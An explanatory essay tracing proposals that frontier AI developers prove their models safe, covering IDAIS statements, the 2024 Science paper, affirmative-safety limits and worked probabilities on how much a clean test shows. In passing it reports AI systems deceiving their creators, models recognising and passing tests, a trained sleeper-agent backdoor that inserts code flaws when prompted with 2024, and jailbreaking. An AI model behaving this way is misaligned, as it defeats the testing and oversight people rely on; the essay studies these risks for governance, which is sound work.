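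The official definition is much harder to meet because it requires numbers and makes the scientific community the judge of the argument. Scientists disagree deeply about the risks of advanced AI, so if a developer had to convince nearly all of them, hardly any model could pass. The framework avoids this in practice by giving the decision to authorities or a group of independent experts, who would have to estimate what other scientists would accept. The *Noema* wording is closer to the usual practice in engineering, where no design is perfectly safe and engineers assess how much risk remains. But it doesn't specify how low the probability must be or who decides.

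The *Noema* version may be an earlier draft. It also sets a target of a third of all AI research and development spending for funds that support independent safety research, while the target in the official text is only "a significant fraction". If the official text came later, the signatories made their demand on developers stricter but were vaguer about what they wanted from funders.

The Venice group said the science needed to control advanced AI did not yet exist. It wanted funding for methods that would let states check a developer's test results and confirm that the safeguards described in its safety case were in place. It hoped states could eventually use similar methods to check one another, perhaps through mechanisms built into AI chips. Without such methods, the US and Chinese governments would have little reason to trust each other's approvals of domestic models.

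### Shanghai and London: from proof to defence

At the fourth meeting, in July 2025, the participants focused on deception. They wrote that "some AI systems today already demonstrate the capability and propensity" to undermine their creators' efforts at safety and control. Concordia AI's *Special Edition* pointed out that earlier statements had mostly described the dangers as future ones. The evidence also complicated the demand for proof, because tests reveal less about a model that is better at misleading its creators.

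The Shanghai signatories still wanted governments to require safety assurance from developers. According to IDAIS, this would include rigorous evaluations, red-teaming (deliberate attempts to make a model misbehave) and monitoring both before and after deployment. The signatories also asked for red lines that outsiders could verify, an international body to coordinate standards, and research into systems that are safe by design. Such systems could make the burden of proof easier to meet, since developers could cite features of the design as well as test results.

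Besides Hinton, Bengio and Yao, the signatories in Shanghai included Zhu Yibo, co-founder of the Chinese developer Stepfun, and Dan Hendrycks, who advised Elon Musk's company xAI. Hendrycks also directs the Center for AI Safety, which had published the one-sentence statement on extinction in 2023.

The London statement of April 2026 is different. The participants, who met at the Royal Society, worried mainly about terrorists, criminals and lone individuals using AI. They predicted that within a year people with minimal resources would gain some of the cyberattack capabilities of states, and thought some damage was already likely. They expected biological threats to follow more slowly. They mentioned loss of human control only as one of the broader risks ahead. They did not mention safety cases, red lines or an onus on developers.

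The signatories came closest to the earlier demand in their proposals on testing. Governments and developers would together set thresholds of cyber capability. A model that reached one would have to be tested before deployment, and its release might be delayed. They wanted these rules in "a legal compact rather than voluntary commitments alone". A delay would give people time to assess the risks and repair weaknesses, and would matter most for open-weight models, which can't be recalled once people have downloaded them. For biology, the signatories suggested levels of oversight like those for laboratories that handle dangerous germs. The authorities would get early access to the riskiest models, "so consequential judgements are not left to developers alone".

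Under these proposals a government would do much of the testing, whereas under the Venice framework the developer would make the case for safety. A delay still has some of the effect of a reversed burden, because the model is not released while people gather evidence. But the signatories did not explain what would end the delay. The developer carries the burden if it must show that the risk is now acceptable, but if the model can be released after a fixed period unless a government objects, the burden falls on the government.

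The signatories' description of AI in 2026 also shows how much had changed since Beijing. They wrote that frontier systems could find and exploit flaws in every major operating system and browser, and that anyone with access to some of these systems could carry out attacks that once took specialists weeks. That is at least close to the red line on cyberattacks. They also cited controlled studies in which AI gave people substantially more help with virology procedures than the internet alone. A developer that had to prove its model stayed clear of the red line on weapons would have to take this seriously, even though such help is not the same as designing a weapon.

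The emphasis probably changed because of urgency. If dangerous abilities are about to spread to many people, proof from the developer of the next model does nothing about the models people already have. Most of the London recommendations would still help, including fixing software at hospitals and power companies, giving trusted defenders early access to new models, and checking orders for synthetic DNA.

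Between the Shanghai and London meetings, a separate campaign, the *Global Call for AI Red Lines* (2025), urged governments to reach an international agreement by the end of 2026, with clear limits and strong enforcement. It called for all providers of advanced AI to be accountable to the same thresholds. The appeal is only a few paragraphs long, and it does not list the red lines or ask developers to prove that their systems will not cross them. A government could therefore meet its terms with a treaty under which inspectors have to prove a violation. The Beijing statement had asked both for limits and for developers to bear the burden of proof.

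### How far governments shared these views

The organisers invite the participants in the dialogues, many of whom were already worried about extreme risks. Their agreement doesn't represent the opinion of scientists in China or the West generally, or any government's policy. But it shows that well-known Chinese scientists would publicly put the burden of proof on developers in nearly the same words as their Western colleagues, which weakens the objection that only Westerners want such rules.

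The organisers have sometimes suggested that the statements influenced governments. In Beijing, the scientists presented their red lines to senior Chinese officials, who "expressed enthusiasm" according to the press release *Scientists Call For International Cooperation on AI Red Lines* (2024). The press release does not name the officials, and their enthusiasm did not commit any ministry to act. After the Venice meeting, Ya-Qin Zhang said that many governments, including China's, had used the IDAIS statements as a reference when making policy. The press release that quotes him, *Scientists Call for Global AI Safety Preparedness to Avert Catastrophic Risks* (2024), gives no example of such a policy. The International Telecommunication Union, a United Nations agency, cites the Ditchley and Beijing statements in *The Annual AI Governance Report 2025* (2025), so international officials had at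 least noticed them.

Chinese officials have expressed some of the same worries. In 2023, China's ambassador to the United Nations, Zhang Jun, told the Security Council that humanity must keep the ability to "press the stop button at critical moments", according to *Promising Signals on AI Governance from China*. That report is by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American nonprofit that wants an international halt to the most dangerous AI development. This ability resembles the shutdown procedures that the Ditchley group wanted. But being able to stop a system is a much weaker requirement than proving it safe before it starts, because someone still has to notice the danger and decide to stop it.

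The contrast was clear in Shanghai in July 2025, when the scientists' meeting ended just before the World AI Conference, a large event backed by the Chinese government. In his opening speech, Premier Li Qiang called for balancing development and safety and said that humans should always control AI. The conference also published the *Global AI Governance Action Plan* (reproduced by China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, 2025). Concordia AI's summary of the plan's safety measures includes risk assessments, shared testing platforms and systems for tracing misuse. None of these would require a developer to convince a regulator before proceeding. Concordia AI also thought it unclear who would carry out the plan.

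Hinton met Chen Jining, the Communist Party secretary of Shanghai and a member of the Politburo, the same week. Chen described AI as a strategic priority for the city's development, according to Shanghai Municipal Government's *Shanghai hosts AI leaders ahead of WAIC* (2025). He also spoke of coordinating development with safety. The official accounts do not specify which dangers the two men discussed.

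The ideas have had more visible influence on Chinese research institutions. In 2025, several of them formed the China AI Safety and Development Association, which presents itself as a counterpart to other countries' AI safety institutes. An official of China's main economic planning agency said publicly that the association had the government's support. The Carnegie Endowment (2025), an American think tank, called its creation a significant victory for people in China who had long warned of catastrophic risks, but said it had to compete with the government's emphasis on development. At the association's July session, companies endorsed safety commitments that included testing their models. Their disclosures were generic, and nobody had to approve the test results.

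The Shanghai AI Laboratory, some of whose researchers had signed the Venice statement, went further by publishing a framework with Concordia AI for managing severe risks. The framework uses both red lines and early-warning indicators, and the laboratory's researchers tested 18 leading models against them. It closely parallels the Venice statement, but the laboratory's director had proposed yellow and red lines for AI two months before the Venice meeting, so the influence may have run in both directions.

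Brian Tse, who runs Concordia AI and later signed the Shanghai statement, made a similar argument to governments at the AI summit in Seoul in May 2024. According to Concordia AI, he argued that AI's future was so uncertain, and the stakes so high, that governments should apply the precautionary principle, the idea that a serious possible harm can justify action even without proof that it will occur. He concluded that they urgently needed to agree on international red lines. The same reasoning supports making uncertainty count against the developer, although Tse used it to argue for limits.

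Chinese policymakers also use "red line" for more ordinary problems than those on the Beijing list, so an official who supports red lines may have something very different in mind. Ji reported in *Job fears, security risks spark call for Chinese government ‘red lines’* that government advisers at the Boao Forum, an annual conference in southern China, wanted the state to set red lines for AI because they were worried about jobs and data security.

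*Safety of AI needs proof, not promises* (Dong, 2026), published in August 2026 by Dong Ting, an associate professor at Tsinghua University's Center for International Security and Strategy, called for rigorous evaluation of a model's most troubling capabilities before release, including whether it can write attack code or deceive people. But Dong criticized how American companies and institutions used the demand for proof, arguing that terms such as "safety case" and "frontier threshold" had also become tools of industrial policy that protected certain companies and made export controls look respectable. Dong's example was Anthropic's Mythos, which the company at first offered only to selected institutions. American companies had built such models, American institutions had largely written the standards for judging them, and access seemed to follow political alliances more closely than safety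 records.

This is a serious problem for the Venice framework, which leaves the judgement to each country's own authorities in the hope that other countries will recognise it. A Chinese company might fail an American review because its model is dangerous or because the company is Chinese, and outsiders could not easily tell which. The criticism also applies in the other direction, and Dong accepted that an open promise of safety from China, with no outside check, would do little to reassure Washington.

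Dong proposed having third parties run repeatable tests and keeping records of a model's actions that nobody can secretly alter. Cryptography could let a developer prove certain facts to outsiders without revealing the model. Chinese, American and other scientists would decide together what evidence to require before release. Dong compared this to Cold War arms control, in which each side could check the other's weapons without trusting it, but admitted the comparison has limits. Developers update models quickly, and a model may behave differently when it detects a test, so Dong wanted verification to continue for as long as the model is in use.

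## How did the 2024 Science paper come to put the burden of proof on developers?

In October 2023, Bengio, Hinton and 22 other researchers published a short paper on managing the risks of advanced AI. They did not mention a burden of proof or safety cases in its main text. In the version they rewrote for *Science*, published in May 2024, they argued that frontier developers should carry the burden of proof and meet it with safety cases. Several of them had already called in October 2023 for developers to prove safety, and the group added the idea to the paper in two steps.

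### The October paper

In *Managing AI Risks in an Era of Rapid Progress* (2023), Bengio, Hinton and colleagues warned that companies were building systems that could plan, act and pursue goals, and that people might permanently lose control of them. They wrote that if advanced versions of these systems had existed that autumn, nobody would have known how to make them safe or test their safety properly. They wanted large technology companies and public funders to spend at least a third of their AI research budgets on safety and ethical use.

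"Managing extreme AI risks amid rapid progress" also called on governments to register models, protect whistleblowers, collect incident reports and monitor the use of supercomputers. Before a company deployed an advanced model, regulators would test whether it could copy itself, break into computer systems or make pandemic pathogens widely accessible. Developers would be legally accountable for harms they could reasonably have foreseen and prevented. For exceptionally capable future systems, governments would have to be ready to license development or pause it. Until the rules were in place, companies would make if-then commitments, which set out the safety measures they would take if their models showed specified dangerous capabilities.

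Under this plan, regulators would do much of the work of finding dangers. Developers would have to register their models and let regulators test them, but the plan did not specify what should happen if the tests were inconclusive.

TIME reported that the recommendations were not new and closely matched the most popular policies in a survey of experts that May. Russell told the magazine that governments had accepted that the risks were real and were asking what to do. Pieter Abbeel, a robotics researcher at Berkeley who had signed neither of the year's earlier open letters, signed this paper because he preferred its cautiously optimistic tone. The 24 authors may have left out the burden of proof because they wanted a text they could all support, but that is a guess.

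### The authors and their ties to industry

Russell also told TIME that the authors wanted to present thinking "reasonably free of influence from vested interests". A co-author went further, commenting under an online copy of Bengio and colleagues' paper that it had "no participation from industry".

In the *Science* version's declarations, Bengio and colleagues disclosed that Hadfield had been a senior policy adviser to OpenAI from 2018 to 2023. Shai Shalev-Shwartz was chief technology officer of Mobileye, which makes driver-assistance systems. Abbeel had co-founded the robotics company Covariant and was an investment partner at AIX Ventures, a venture capital firm. Anca Dragan, another Berkeley author, had joined Google DeepMind by the time the *Science* paper appeared. Krueger declared that he had been a research director for the British government's taskforce on foundation models in 2023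 and had joined the board of the nonprofit Center for AI Policy in 2024. The declarations omit Ya-Qin Zhang's earlier post as president of Baidu.

Mobileye and Covariant would probably not have to prove a frontier model safe, so links to them have little bearing on the demand. Links to OpenAI and Google DeepMind matter more, but it is hard to tell which way they would sway an author. A frontier developer might want a lighter burden for itself, or a heavy one that smaller rivals could not afford.

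### How the burden of proof entered the text

The first step was a revision of the October paper, with the same title and the same 24 authors. Bengio and colleagues added a sentence saying that regulators' safety standards should follow good risk management, which would place "the onus on companies" to demonstrate that the danger stays within an acceptable limit under their plans. Because the sentence appears in a passage on systems with hazardous capabilities, a company could have read it as applying only after somebody had found such a capability. The revision still does not mention safety cases.

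In *Science*, Bengio and colleagues put the burden of proof on developers of frontier AI, whether or not anyone had yet found a hazardous capability. Trevor Darrell, who works on computer vision at Berkeley, joined as the 25th author. The psychologist Daniel Kahneman, one of the original 24 authors, had died in March 2024, and his co-authors kept his name on the paper. The four-page, peer-reviewed article appeared on 20 May, the day before an international AI summit opened in Seoul.

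| | October 2023 | Revision of the October paper | *Science*, May 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Burden of proof | Absent | One sentence, in a passage on systems with hazardous capabilities | On developers of frontier AI |
| Safety cases | Absent | Absent | The developer's means of meeting the burden |
| Testing | Regulators test models before deployment | The same | Outside auditors get deep access from the start of development, and governments also arrange independent tests |
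| Power to stop | Governments prepare to pause development | Governments prepare to halt development and deployment | The same |
| Liability | For harms that developers could foresee and prevent | The same | Also for safety claims that turn out to be false |

At least five of the authors had endorsed the idea by October 2023, when Bengio, Yao, Russell, Ya-Qin Zhang and Hadfield signed the Ditchley statement, which called on developers to satisfy regulators that their systems would not cross red lines. The main text of the October paper contained only part of the group's proposals. Common Dreams, an American news site, reported that they released a policy supplement on the same day. Insurance Journal (2023) quoted the authors as wanting governments to "mandate that companies are legally liable" for foreseeable harms, wording that does not appear in the main text and may come from the supplement.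 That the main text does not mention a burden of proof is therefore weak evidence that the authors opposed one.

The *Science* paper does not explain why the safety case was added, but its authors' other work suggests where the idea came from. In March 2024, Krueger and three co-authors, including Clymer and Gabrieli, published *Safety Cases*, a long study of how a developer could build a safety case for advanced AI. In April, Hadfield and others published a proposal for developers to report information about their systems to governments and other parties. The *Science* paper cites both. By May the group had a detailed model of what the proof might look like, which it had lacked in October.

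### What a clean test leaves open

The argument in *Science* starts from the limits of testing. Bengio and colleagues described current tests for dangerous capabilities as spot-checks and attempts to demonstrate a capability in particular settings. They warned that a model may pass these tests and still show the capability in a slightly different setting or after someone improves the model.

Research published between the two papers supports both parts of this. In December 2023, Tom Davidson and colleagues reviewed ways of improving a finished model, such as giving it tools or better prompts. Most of the improvements they studied raised test scores as much as using five times the training compute would have, usually at a tiny fraction of the cost. A test on the day of release may therefore miss what users can get the model to do a few months later.

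In January 2024, Evan Hubinger of Anthropic and colleagues, two of whom also co-wrote the *Science* paper, reported an experiment on hidden behaviour. They trained models to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and to insert security flaws when it gave 2024. Standard safety training did not reliably remove the behaviour. A tester who never mentioned 2024 could have run thousands of checks without finding it. Because the researchers trained the behaviour in deliberately, the experiment does not show how often such behaviour arises by accident.

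As a hypothetical example, suppose there is a 10 percent chance that a model has a certain dangerous capability. A test detects the capability 70 percent of the time when it is present and never gives a false alarm. Of 1,000 such models, 100 would have the capability, and 30 of those would pass the test, along with all 900 models without it. A clean result therefore lowers the chance that a model has the capability from 10 percent to about 3.2 percent (30 in 930).

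In general, if *q* is the chance of the capability before the test and *d* is the test's detection rate, the chance after a clean result is

*q*(1 − *d*) / [*q*(1 − *d*) + (1 − *q*)].

If the regulator wants this chance to be below 1 in 1,000 and *q* is 10 percent, the test would have to find the capability about 99.1 percent of the time. The table gives the same calculation for other values of *q*.

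| Chance of the capability before the test | Chance left after a clean result from a 70 percent test | Detection rate needed to get below 1 in 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 percent | 0.3 percent | about 90.1 percent |
| 10 percent | 3.2 percent | about 99.1 percent |
| 50 percent | 23.1 percent | about 99.9 percent |

More tests would help if they failed for unrelated reasons. Four independent tests, each with a detection rate of 70 percent, would bring the chance in the 10 percent case down to about 0.09 percent. But tests of the same model often share blind spots. If 5 percent of dangerous models would pass every available test, perhaps because they recognise tests or because nobody has thought of the right prompt, no number of clean results could bring the chance below about 0.55 percent. These calculations also make real testing look better than it is, because nobody knows the detection rate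 of a test for a capability that no model has yet shown.

This part of the argument is sound, but it does not settle who should bear the remaining doubt. If the capability were writing insulting poems, a company could reasonably release a model with a 3.2 percent chance of having it. The argument therefore also depends on the judgement that the possible harm is extreme. Given both, it is reasonable not to accept a clean test as proof of safety.

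The same limits make the task harder for developers, who have to use much the same tests. However, Bengio and colleagues asked developers to show that their plans keep the risk acceptable, not to prove that a dangerous capability is absent. The plans can include safeguards that would work even if the model had the capability.

Three of the authors, Bengio, Hadfield and Russell, thought that this would not be enough for every system. In April 2024, also in *Science*, they joined Michael Cohen and Noam Kolt in writing *Regulating advanced artificial agents*. The five argued that a sufficiently capable agent that plans far ahead could recognise a test and behave well during it. They proposed that governments should not permit developers to build such agents at all.

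### Who knows enough to judge a model

Bengio and colleagues put the burden of proof on developers partly because existing tests were weak and they doubted that governments could quickly gain the expertise to evaluate frontier models reliably. This was a shift in emphasis from October, when they had relied mainly on regulators to find dangerous capabilities.

The University of Oxford's press release for the paper, *World leaders still need to wake up to AI risks*, compares the $10 million annual budget of the US AI Safety Institute, a new government body, with the FDA's $6.7 billion. This exaggerates the gap, because the FDA also oversees food and thousands of medicines and devices. Still, $10 million was about a tenth of the estimated cost of training one frontier model. Governments could reduce the problem by spending more, as the paper urged, and some had begun to hire specialists, including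 Krueger. The premise is therefore a forecast about how fast governments will move, and a country that built a strong testing agency would have less need to put the burden of proof on developers.

Officials who can't evaluate a model may also be unable to evaluate a long technical argument about it, which is a difficulty for the paper's proposal. But reviewing a case is easier than investigating from nothing, because a reviewer can reject it after finding one serious gap, whereas a tester has to find the dangerous behaviour itself. Under the reversed burden, an official who can't follow the argument should also refuse approval. This protects the public only if the official is willing to refuse a company because its argument was hard to follow, even when the company has already spent a hundred million dollars.

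Developers have long experience with their own systems, and the authors thought safety cases could make use of it. *Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development* (Kolt, Anderljung and colleagues, April 2024), a proposal Hadfield co-wrote, starts from the same observation that companies building and deploying frontier systems have significant access to the information needed to reduce the risks. A developer knows what data it used and which tests an earlier version failed, while outsiders may see only the finished product.

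One objection is that developers also have the most to gain from a favourable answer. By choosing which results to report, they can turn good evidence into almost none without making a false statement. In the invented example, suppose the developer runs three independent tests, each with a detection rate of 70 percent, and tells the regulator about only one clean result. A regulator who believes there was only one test will put the chance of danger at 3.2 percent. But a dangerous model would pass at least one of the three tests about 66 percent of the time, so the true figure is about 6.8 percent. If the developer had reported three clean results out of three, the figure would have been 0.3 percent.

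Developers' self-interest is also a reason to put the burden on them, though. If others have to prove danger, a developer may gain from not looking for it, since anything it finds could delay the release. If the developer has to prove safety, it has to pay for the search for evidence. The objection is therefore a reason not to trust the developer's evidence without checking it, or to let the developer decide whether that evidence is good enough. An essay from the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British think tank, makes a similar distinction about regulation, saying that companies have relevant knowledge but also "a clear conflict of interest" in setting the terms.

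Bengio and colleagues dealt with much of this by asking that outside auditors be allowed, from the start of development, to examine the inside of the model and retrain it. Krueger and others had argued in January 2024 that auditors who can only send a model questions and read its answers will miss too much. Protecting whistleblowers would help with selective reporting, since staff could reveal tests that the company left out. These measures don't remove the conflict of interest, and auditors paid by the company might share some of it.

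### Precedents from other industries

Bengio and colleagues presented the reversed burden of proof as normal practice and named aviation, medical devices and defence software as industries where companies make safety cases. They cited guidance from Eurocontrol (the European air traffic organisation), the FDA (on infusion pumps) and the British Ministry of Defence. Clymer and colleagues count six industries in Britain that use safety cases.

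These examples show that companies can carry the burden of proof and still sell products, which helps answer the claim that the demand is outlandish. They are weaker evidence that the method will work for frontier AI. An infusion pump has one main job, and its maker can list most of the ways it could fail, such as delivering too much or too little of a drug, letting air into the line, or stopping without sounding an alarm. The maker can also test thousands of pumps and learn from decades of accidents. There is no such list for a general-purpose model, because people can use it for almost anything and, as the authors stressed, new capabilities appear without anyone programming them.

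Pump makers also do not have to test a product that might behave differently because it has detected the test. The precedents therefore give stronger support for placing the burden on developers than for believing that anyone can meet it. "Managing extreme AI risks amid rapid progress" seems to accept this, since it calls for research breakthroughs in testing and in understanding how models work.

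### Agreement among people who disagree

The last premise is political. People disagree widely about how capable AI will become, and a rule that assumes rapid progress will look absurd to anyone who expects slow progress. Bengio and colleagues argued that both sides could accept safety cases because a system with limited capabilities is easier to show safe. For example, if a model cannot write working code, its developer can easily show that it will not hack into a bank's computers. People who think AI will stay weak should therefore expect the rule to place little burden on developers, and people who expect very powerful systems would be protected if those systems arrive.

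"Managing extreme AI risks amid rapid progress" applied the same reasoning to safeguards. According to the University of Oxford, the paper called for policies that take effect automatically when AI reaches certain capability levels and relax if progress slows. Legislators could then pass a strict rule without first agreeing on how fast AI will advance.

The reasoning works well for plainly weak systems but less well near the frontier, where people disagree about what a model can do now as well as about the future. For example, three reviewers could see the same clean result from the 70 percent test but start with different estimates of the chance of danger. A reviewer who started at 1 percent would end at 0.3 percent, one who started at 10 percent would end at 3.2 percent, and one who started at 50 percent would end at 23.1 percent. If the acceptable limit is 1 percent, the first would approve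 the model and the other two would refuse. All three accept the rule, but their original disagreement leads them to disagree about whether the developer has met it.

A sceptic about AI progress would then have good reason to ask who the reviewers are, because officials who began with the highest estimate could spend years requesting evidence from a developer with a harmless model. As models improve, fewer of them are easy to show to be safe. Companies whose tests for help with biological weapons were inconclusive in 2025 could no longer rely only on the argument that their models were too weak to be dangerous.

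### What the authors left to governments

Bengio and colleagues wanted governments to set the limits on risk, turn good practice into official rules, and employ experts and outside auditors to assess companies' safety cases and test models independently. Governments would also hold developers liable if their safety claims later proved false. For exceptionally capable systems, governments would need the power to license development, keep AI out of key roles in society, and halt development or deployment until adequate protections were ready. They could also control access to such systems and require security strong enough to keep out hackers working for other states.

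Setting the limits on risk is partly a question of values. A developer can estimate the chance that its model will contribute to a disaster, but it has no special authority to decide what chance other people should have to live with. "Managing extreme AI risks amid rapid progress" gives no figure for acceptable risk, names no agency, and does not fix the stage of development at which a developer must submit its case, so governments could follow the paper and still adopt very different rules.

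According to the University of Oxford's press release, companies should have to show that their systems "cannot cause harm", which is a much harsher demand than the paper's. No useful model could meet that standard if it were taken literally, since somebody could always use the model to write a convincing lie. Under the paper's proposal, developers would have to keep risks within acceptable limits, which allows some harm and leaves governments to decide how much. The press release was probably just worded carelessly, because it also calls for safeguards that match the level of risk. Still, the wording would have misled a legislator who didn't read the paper.

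In October, some developers and commentators had already warned that licensing would favour large companies, which could more easily bear the cost. Bengio told TIME that this was a "completely false argument", since only companies building the largest and most capable models would need a licence. He thought the greater danger was that companies would influence the law and weaken it. Russell also dismissed the criticism, saying that sandwich shops face more regulation than AI companies and that tens of thousands of new cafes and restaurants still open every year. Bengio's reply addresses the concern about small companies that build small models, but not about a new company that wants to build a frontier model. That company would have to prove its model safe without the staff, records or earlier models of an established rival.

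Liability is meant to discourage developers from making false safety claims. A safety case would help people who sue, because it would record what the developer knew and promised. But it is often unclear whether a claim about risk was false. If a developer puts the chance of a disaster at 1 in 1,000 and the disaster happens, the estimate may have been wrong or the developer may have been unlucky. Specific claims, such as that a filter blocks all requests for help with a certain germ, are much easier to disprove.

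"Managing extreme AI risks amid rapid progress" also calls for developers to be liable for harms they could reasonably have foreseen and prevented. In an ordinary lawsuit, the injured person would usually have to prove that the harm was foreseeable and preventable, so the burden of proof would shift from the developer to the victim after release.

Liability may come too late to matter for the largest harms. According to an essay in Noema, if an AI system killed a million people, the damages would bankrupt the company and exceed any plausible insurance policy. Because a company cannot lose more than it owns, it has too little reason to prevent losses larger than that. A proposal published on Oxford Law Blogs (2025), modelled on American schemes that cover the debts of failed insurers, would make frontier companies jointly liable for catastrophic damages that one of them could not pay. Each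 company would then have a reason to care about its rivals' safety cases as well as its own.

People still disagreed in August 2026 about who should pay for harm caused by AI agents. According to Axios' *Making companies liable could rein in runaway AI* (2026), a core disagreement was whether companies should pay for any harm their agents cause, or only when they failed to take reasonable precautions. Responsibility may also be divided among the company that made the model, the one that hosts it, the one that adapted it and the person who gave it the task. A safety case from the company that made the model can't easily cover what the other three will do.

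## What did the first proposals for "affirmative safety" require?

Bengio and colleagues left governments to decide how much risk from frontier AI was acceptable. A smaller group of researchers, including Krueger, had already proposed example limits and suggested what a company might show a regulator to prove it was staying below them. Under their principle, which they called affirmative safety, a developer has to present evidence that risks are below a set limit, even if nobody has found evidence of danger.

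### The demand before the term

Akash Wasil, an AI policy researcher, called for affirmative safety, without using the term, in an April 2023 blog post titled *Reframing the burden of proof*. Wasil objected that some people who tested models seemed to assume a model was safe unless testers found something wrong with it. Some had even suggested that companies should be free to release any model in which ARC Evals could find no fault.

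In another copy of the post, *Shifting the burden of proof*, Wasil argued that the possible end of humanity, or of its control over its future, far outweighed the benefit of having safe AI a few years or decades sooner. Wasil also argued that tests might never become good enough to catch nearly all the dangers, and that it made sense to give developers the harder job because they had more money, skill and access to models than outside auditors.

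One commenter on *Reframing the burden of proof* thought the most obvious reading of its rule was a ban on all AI development, since nobody knew what a proof of safety would look like. Another preferred the phrase "burden of evidence" and expected that a company would in practice report how hard it had tried to make its model misbehave, and that it had found no problems. But such a report contains only an absence of evidence of danger, which Wasil wanted regulators to stop accepting. Others discussed which regulator to copy. Critics attack the FDA both for delaying good drugs and for approving bad ones, whereas too much caution in aviation mostly costs money.

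### A ban, with a burden of proof below it

The term "affirmative safety" seems to have entered AI policy in October 2023, when Miotti and Wasil (2023), in *Taking control*, called on governments to require "affirmative safety evaluations". Both worked for the campaign group Control AI, and Miotti also worked for the AI company Conjecture. They wrote the paper for the British government's upcoming AI Safety Summit and considered only one danger, human extinction. They thought companies' own safety policies wrongly presumed that a model was safe until auditors showed otherwise.

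The plan depends on how much computing power a developer uses to train a system, measured in basic arithmetic operations. It would reserve the most powerful systems for a Multinational AGI Consortium (MAGIC), a secure research project run jointly by governments.

| Computing power used in training | Who may build the system | What they must show |
|---|---|---|
| Below the danger threshold | Anyone | Nothing |
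| From the danger threshold up to 10²⁴ operations | Companies | Affirmative evidence, which must convince a regulator that the extinction risk is acceptably low |
| Above 10²⁴ operations | Only MAGIC | Compelling affirmative evidence, which must satisfy its own researchers and world leaders |

Companies in the middle tier would have to provide evidence before building a system and before releasing it to the public. Government inspectors would check the results. MAGIC would certify the national regulators and adjust the upper limit as algorithms improved.

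Miotti and Wasil described 10²⁴ operations as around the size of ChatGPT. They gave no figure for the danger threshold, but it had to be lower than that. The middle tier, where the plan put the burden of proof on companies, therefore covered only systems no larger than a product already on the market. The plan would have banned larger systems, which worried Miotti and Wasil more, regardless of any evidence a company offered.

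They gave some examples of what a company might have to show:

- It understands how its system reaches conclusions.
- It can keep the model from using a particular fact or set of facts.
- It can prevent the model from ever producing certain content.
- It knows all the facts that the model knows.
- It has a convincing case that the model cannot deceive people on its own initiative.
- Jailbreaking the model, which means getting it to ignore its safeguards, would cost more than a set amount, such as $100,000.

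The last criterion is the easiest to test, since a regulator could offer a growing reward to anyone who succeeds. But a jailbreak is often a piece of text, so whoever finds one can share it for free. A high price for the first discovery therefore protects the public only if the company quickly notices and blocks each new jailbreak. The other criteria are much harder to meet. For example, no company could list everything a large language model has learned from its training data. Miotti and Wasil called the criteria illustrative and admitted that AI experts did not know how to show affirmative safety.

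They did require, at a minimum, compelling evidence that a system would not deceive people autonomously. Five months later, the scientists in Beijing included a similar prohibition in their list of red lines.

Miotti and Wasil also planned for cases where the evidence turned out to be wrong. Governments would need a "kill switch", a way to make companies stop training a system or withdraw it from use, and would practise using it every few months. In one drill, officials would imagine that a new way of prompting ChatGPT let users carry out very dangerous cyberattacks. They would then contact OpenAI and have the real ChatGPT taken offline for a few minutes.

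For the summit, Miotti and Wasil drafted a sentence in which governments would agree that "the onus should be on companies" to demonstrate safety before developing and deploying frontier systems. They suggested that Britain could start by writing a minimal list of properties that developers should demonstrate, and that a government taskforce could make sure they did so before each critical experiment and public release. They said in advance that they would consider the summit's outcome insufficient if its measures did not put the burden of proof on companies.

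The summit did not meet that test. *Affirmative safety* (Wasil, Clymer and colleagues, 2024) noted the following April that the 28 countries that signed the summit's declaration acknowledged the potential for catastrophic harm. Governments also recognised that frontier developers are responsible for ensuring that their systems are safe. But a company can claim to have met that responsibility without showing anyone evidence.

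### Limits on eight kinds of harm

The 2024 paper by Wasil and five co-authors left out the ban, the consortium and the fixed amount of computing power. The co-authors included Krueger, Joshua Clymer of Columbia University and Evan Murphy of the University of California, Berkeley. A month earlier, Clymer, Krueger and others had written in *Safety Cases* that researchers were asking developers for evidence of safety, but that nobody had specified what the evidence should look like.

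Wasil and colleagues proposed that regulators choose the categories of risk and set a limit for each. A developer would then have to show that its "development and deployment practices" kept each risk below the limit. It could count the effect of its safeguards, because the claim concerns its practices as well as the model. The rule would cover only highly capable systems that pose risks to society as a whole.

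They suggested these limits as examples:

| Example limit | Harms |
|---|---|
| 1 in 100,000 | Biological weapons made with AI; AI-enabled cyberattacks that threaten national security; other major threats to national security; widespread loss of control over AI |
| 1 in 10,000 | Widespread, significant increases in discrimination; misinformation that threatens democracy or national security |
| 1 in 1,000 | An unprecedented concentration of power; an unexpected economic shock from automation |

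The range of risks is much wider than in the 2023 paper. It includes discrimination and corporate power, the AI Now Institute's main concerns, as well as extinction. Wasil and colleagues stressed that the categories and figures were illustrative, and that regulators should not read them as a ranking of priorities.

Even as illustrations, some of the limits would be hard to apply. The limits on concentrated power and economic shock cover cases where society has not prepared adequately, so a developer would have to predict what governments will do. An economic shock would also probably come from many companies' products combined, so no single company could show that it would not happen. The limit for loss of control, which could kill everyone, is the same as the limit for a serious cyber threat to one country.

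### What "1 in 100,000" could mean

Wasil and colleagues did not specify whether their limits, such as a 1 in 100,000 chance, apply per year, per release or over the whole time a model is in use, or whether each company gets its own allowance.

The differences are large. If each of *n* independent occasions has a chance *p* of disaster, the chance of at least one disaster is 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ, or about *np* when *np* is small. The table below assumes ten frontier developers that together release fifty models a year, each exactly at the limit.

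| What the limit applies to | Chance of disaster in a year | Chance over twenty years |
|---|---|---|
| The whole industry, each year | 1 in 100,000 | 0.02 percent |
| Each developer, each year | 1 in 10,000 | 0.2 percent |
| Each release | about 1 in 2,000 | about 1 percent |

If the limit applies to each release, the four harms in the strictest group would together have about a 4 percent chance of causing at least one disaster in twenty years. The looser limits would allow much more risk. At 1 in 1,000 per release, an economic shock would have about a 5 percent chance of happening within a year and a 63 percent chance within twenty. Such high risks are unlikely to have been intended, so the limits were probably not meant to apply to each release, but a company that wanted an easier test could read them that way. To keep the combined risk from all fifty releases to 1 in 100,000 a year, a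 regulator would have to hold each release to about 1 in 5 million.

Other researchers did give a unit. IAPS's *Responsible Scaling*, which compares government guidance with company policy, suggests risk thresholds as yearly chances, ranging from 0.01 percent down to 0.00000001 percent. These thresholds apply to the risk before a company adds safeguards, whereas Wasil and colleagues were concerned with the risk that remains afterwards. Buhl and colleagues also used a yearly figure in their example of a safety case.

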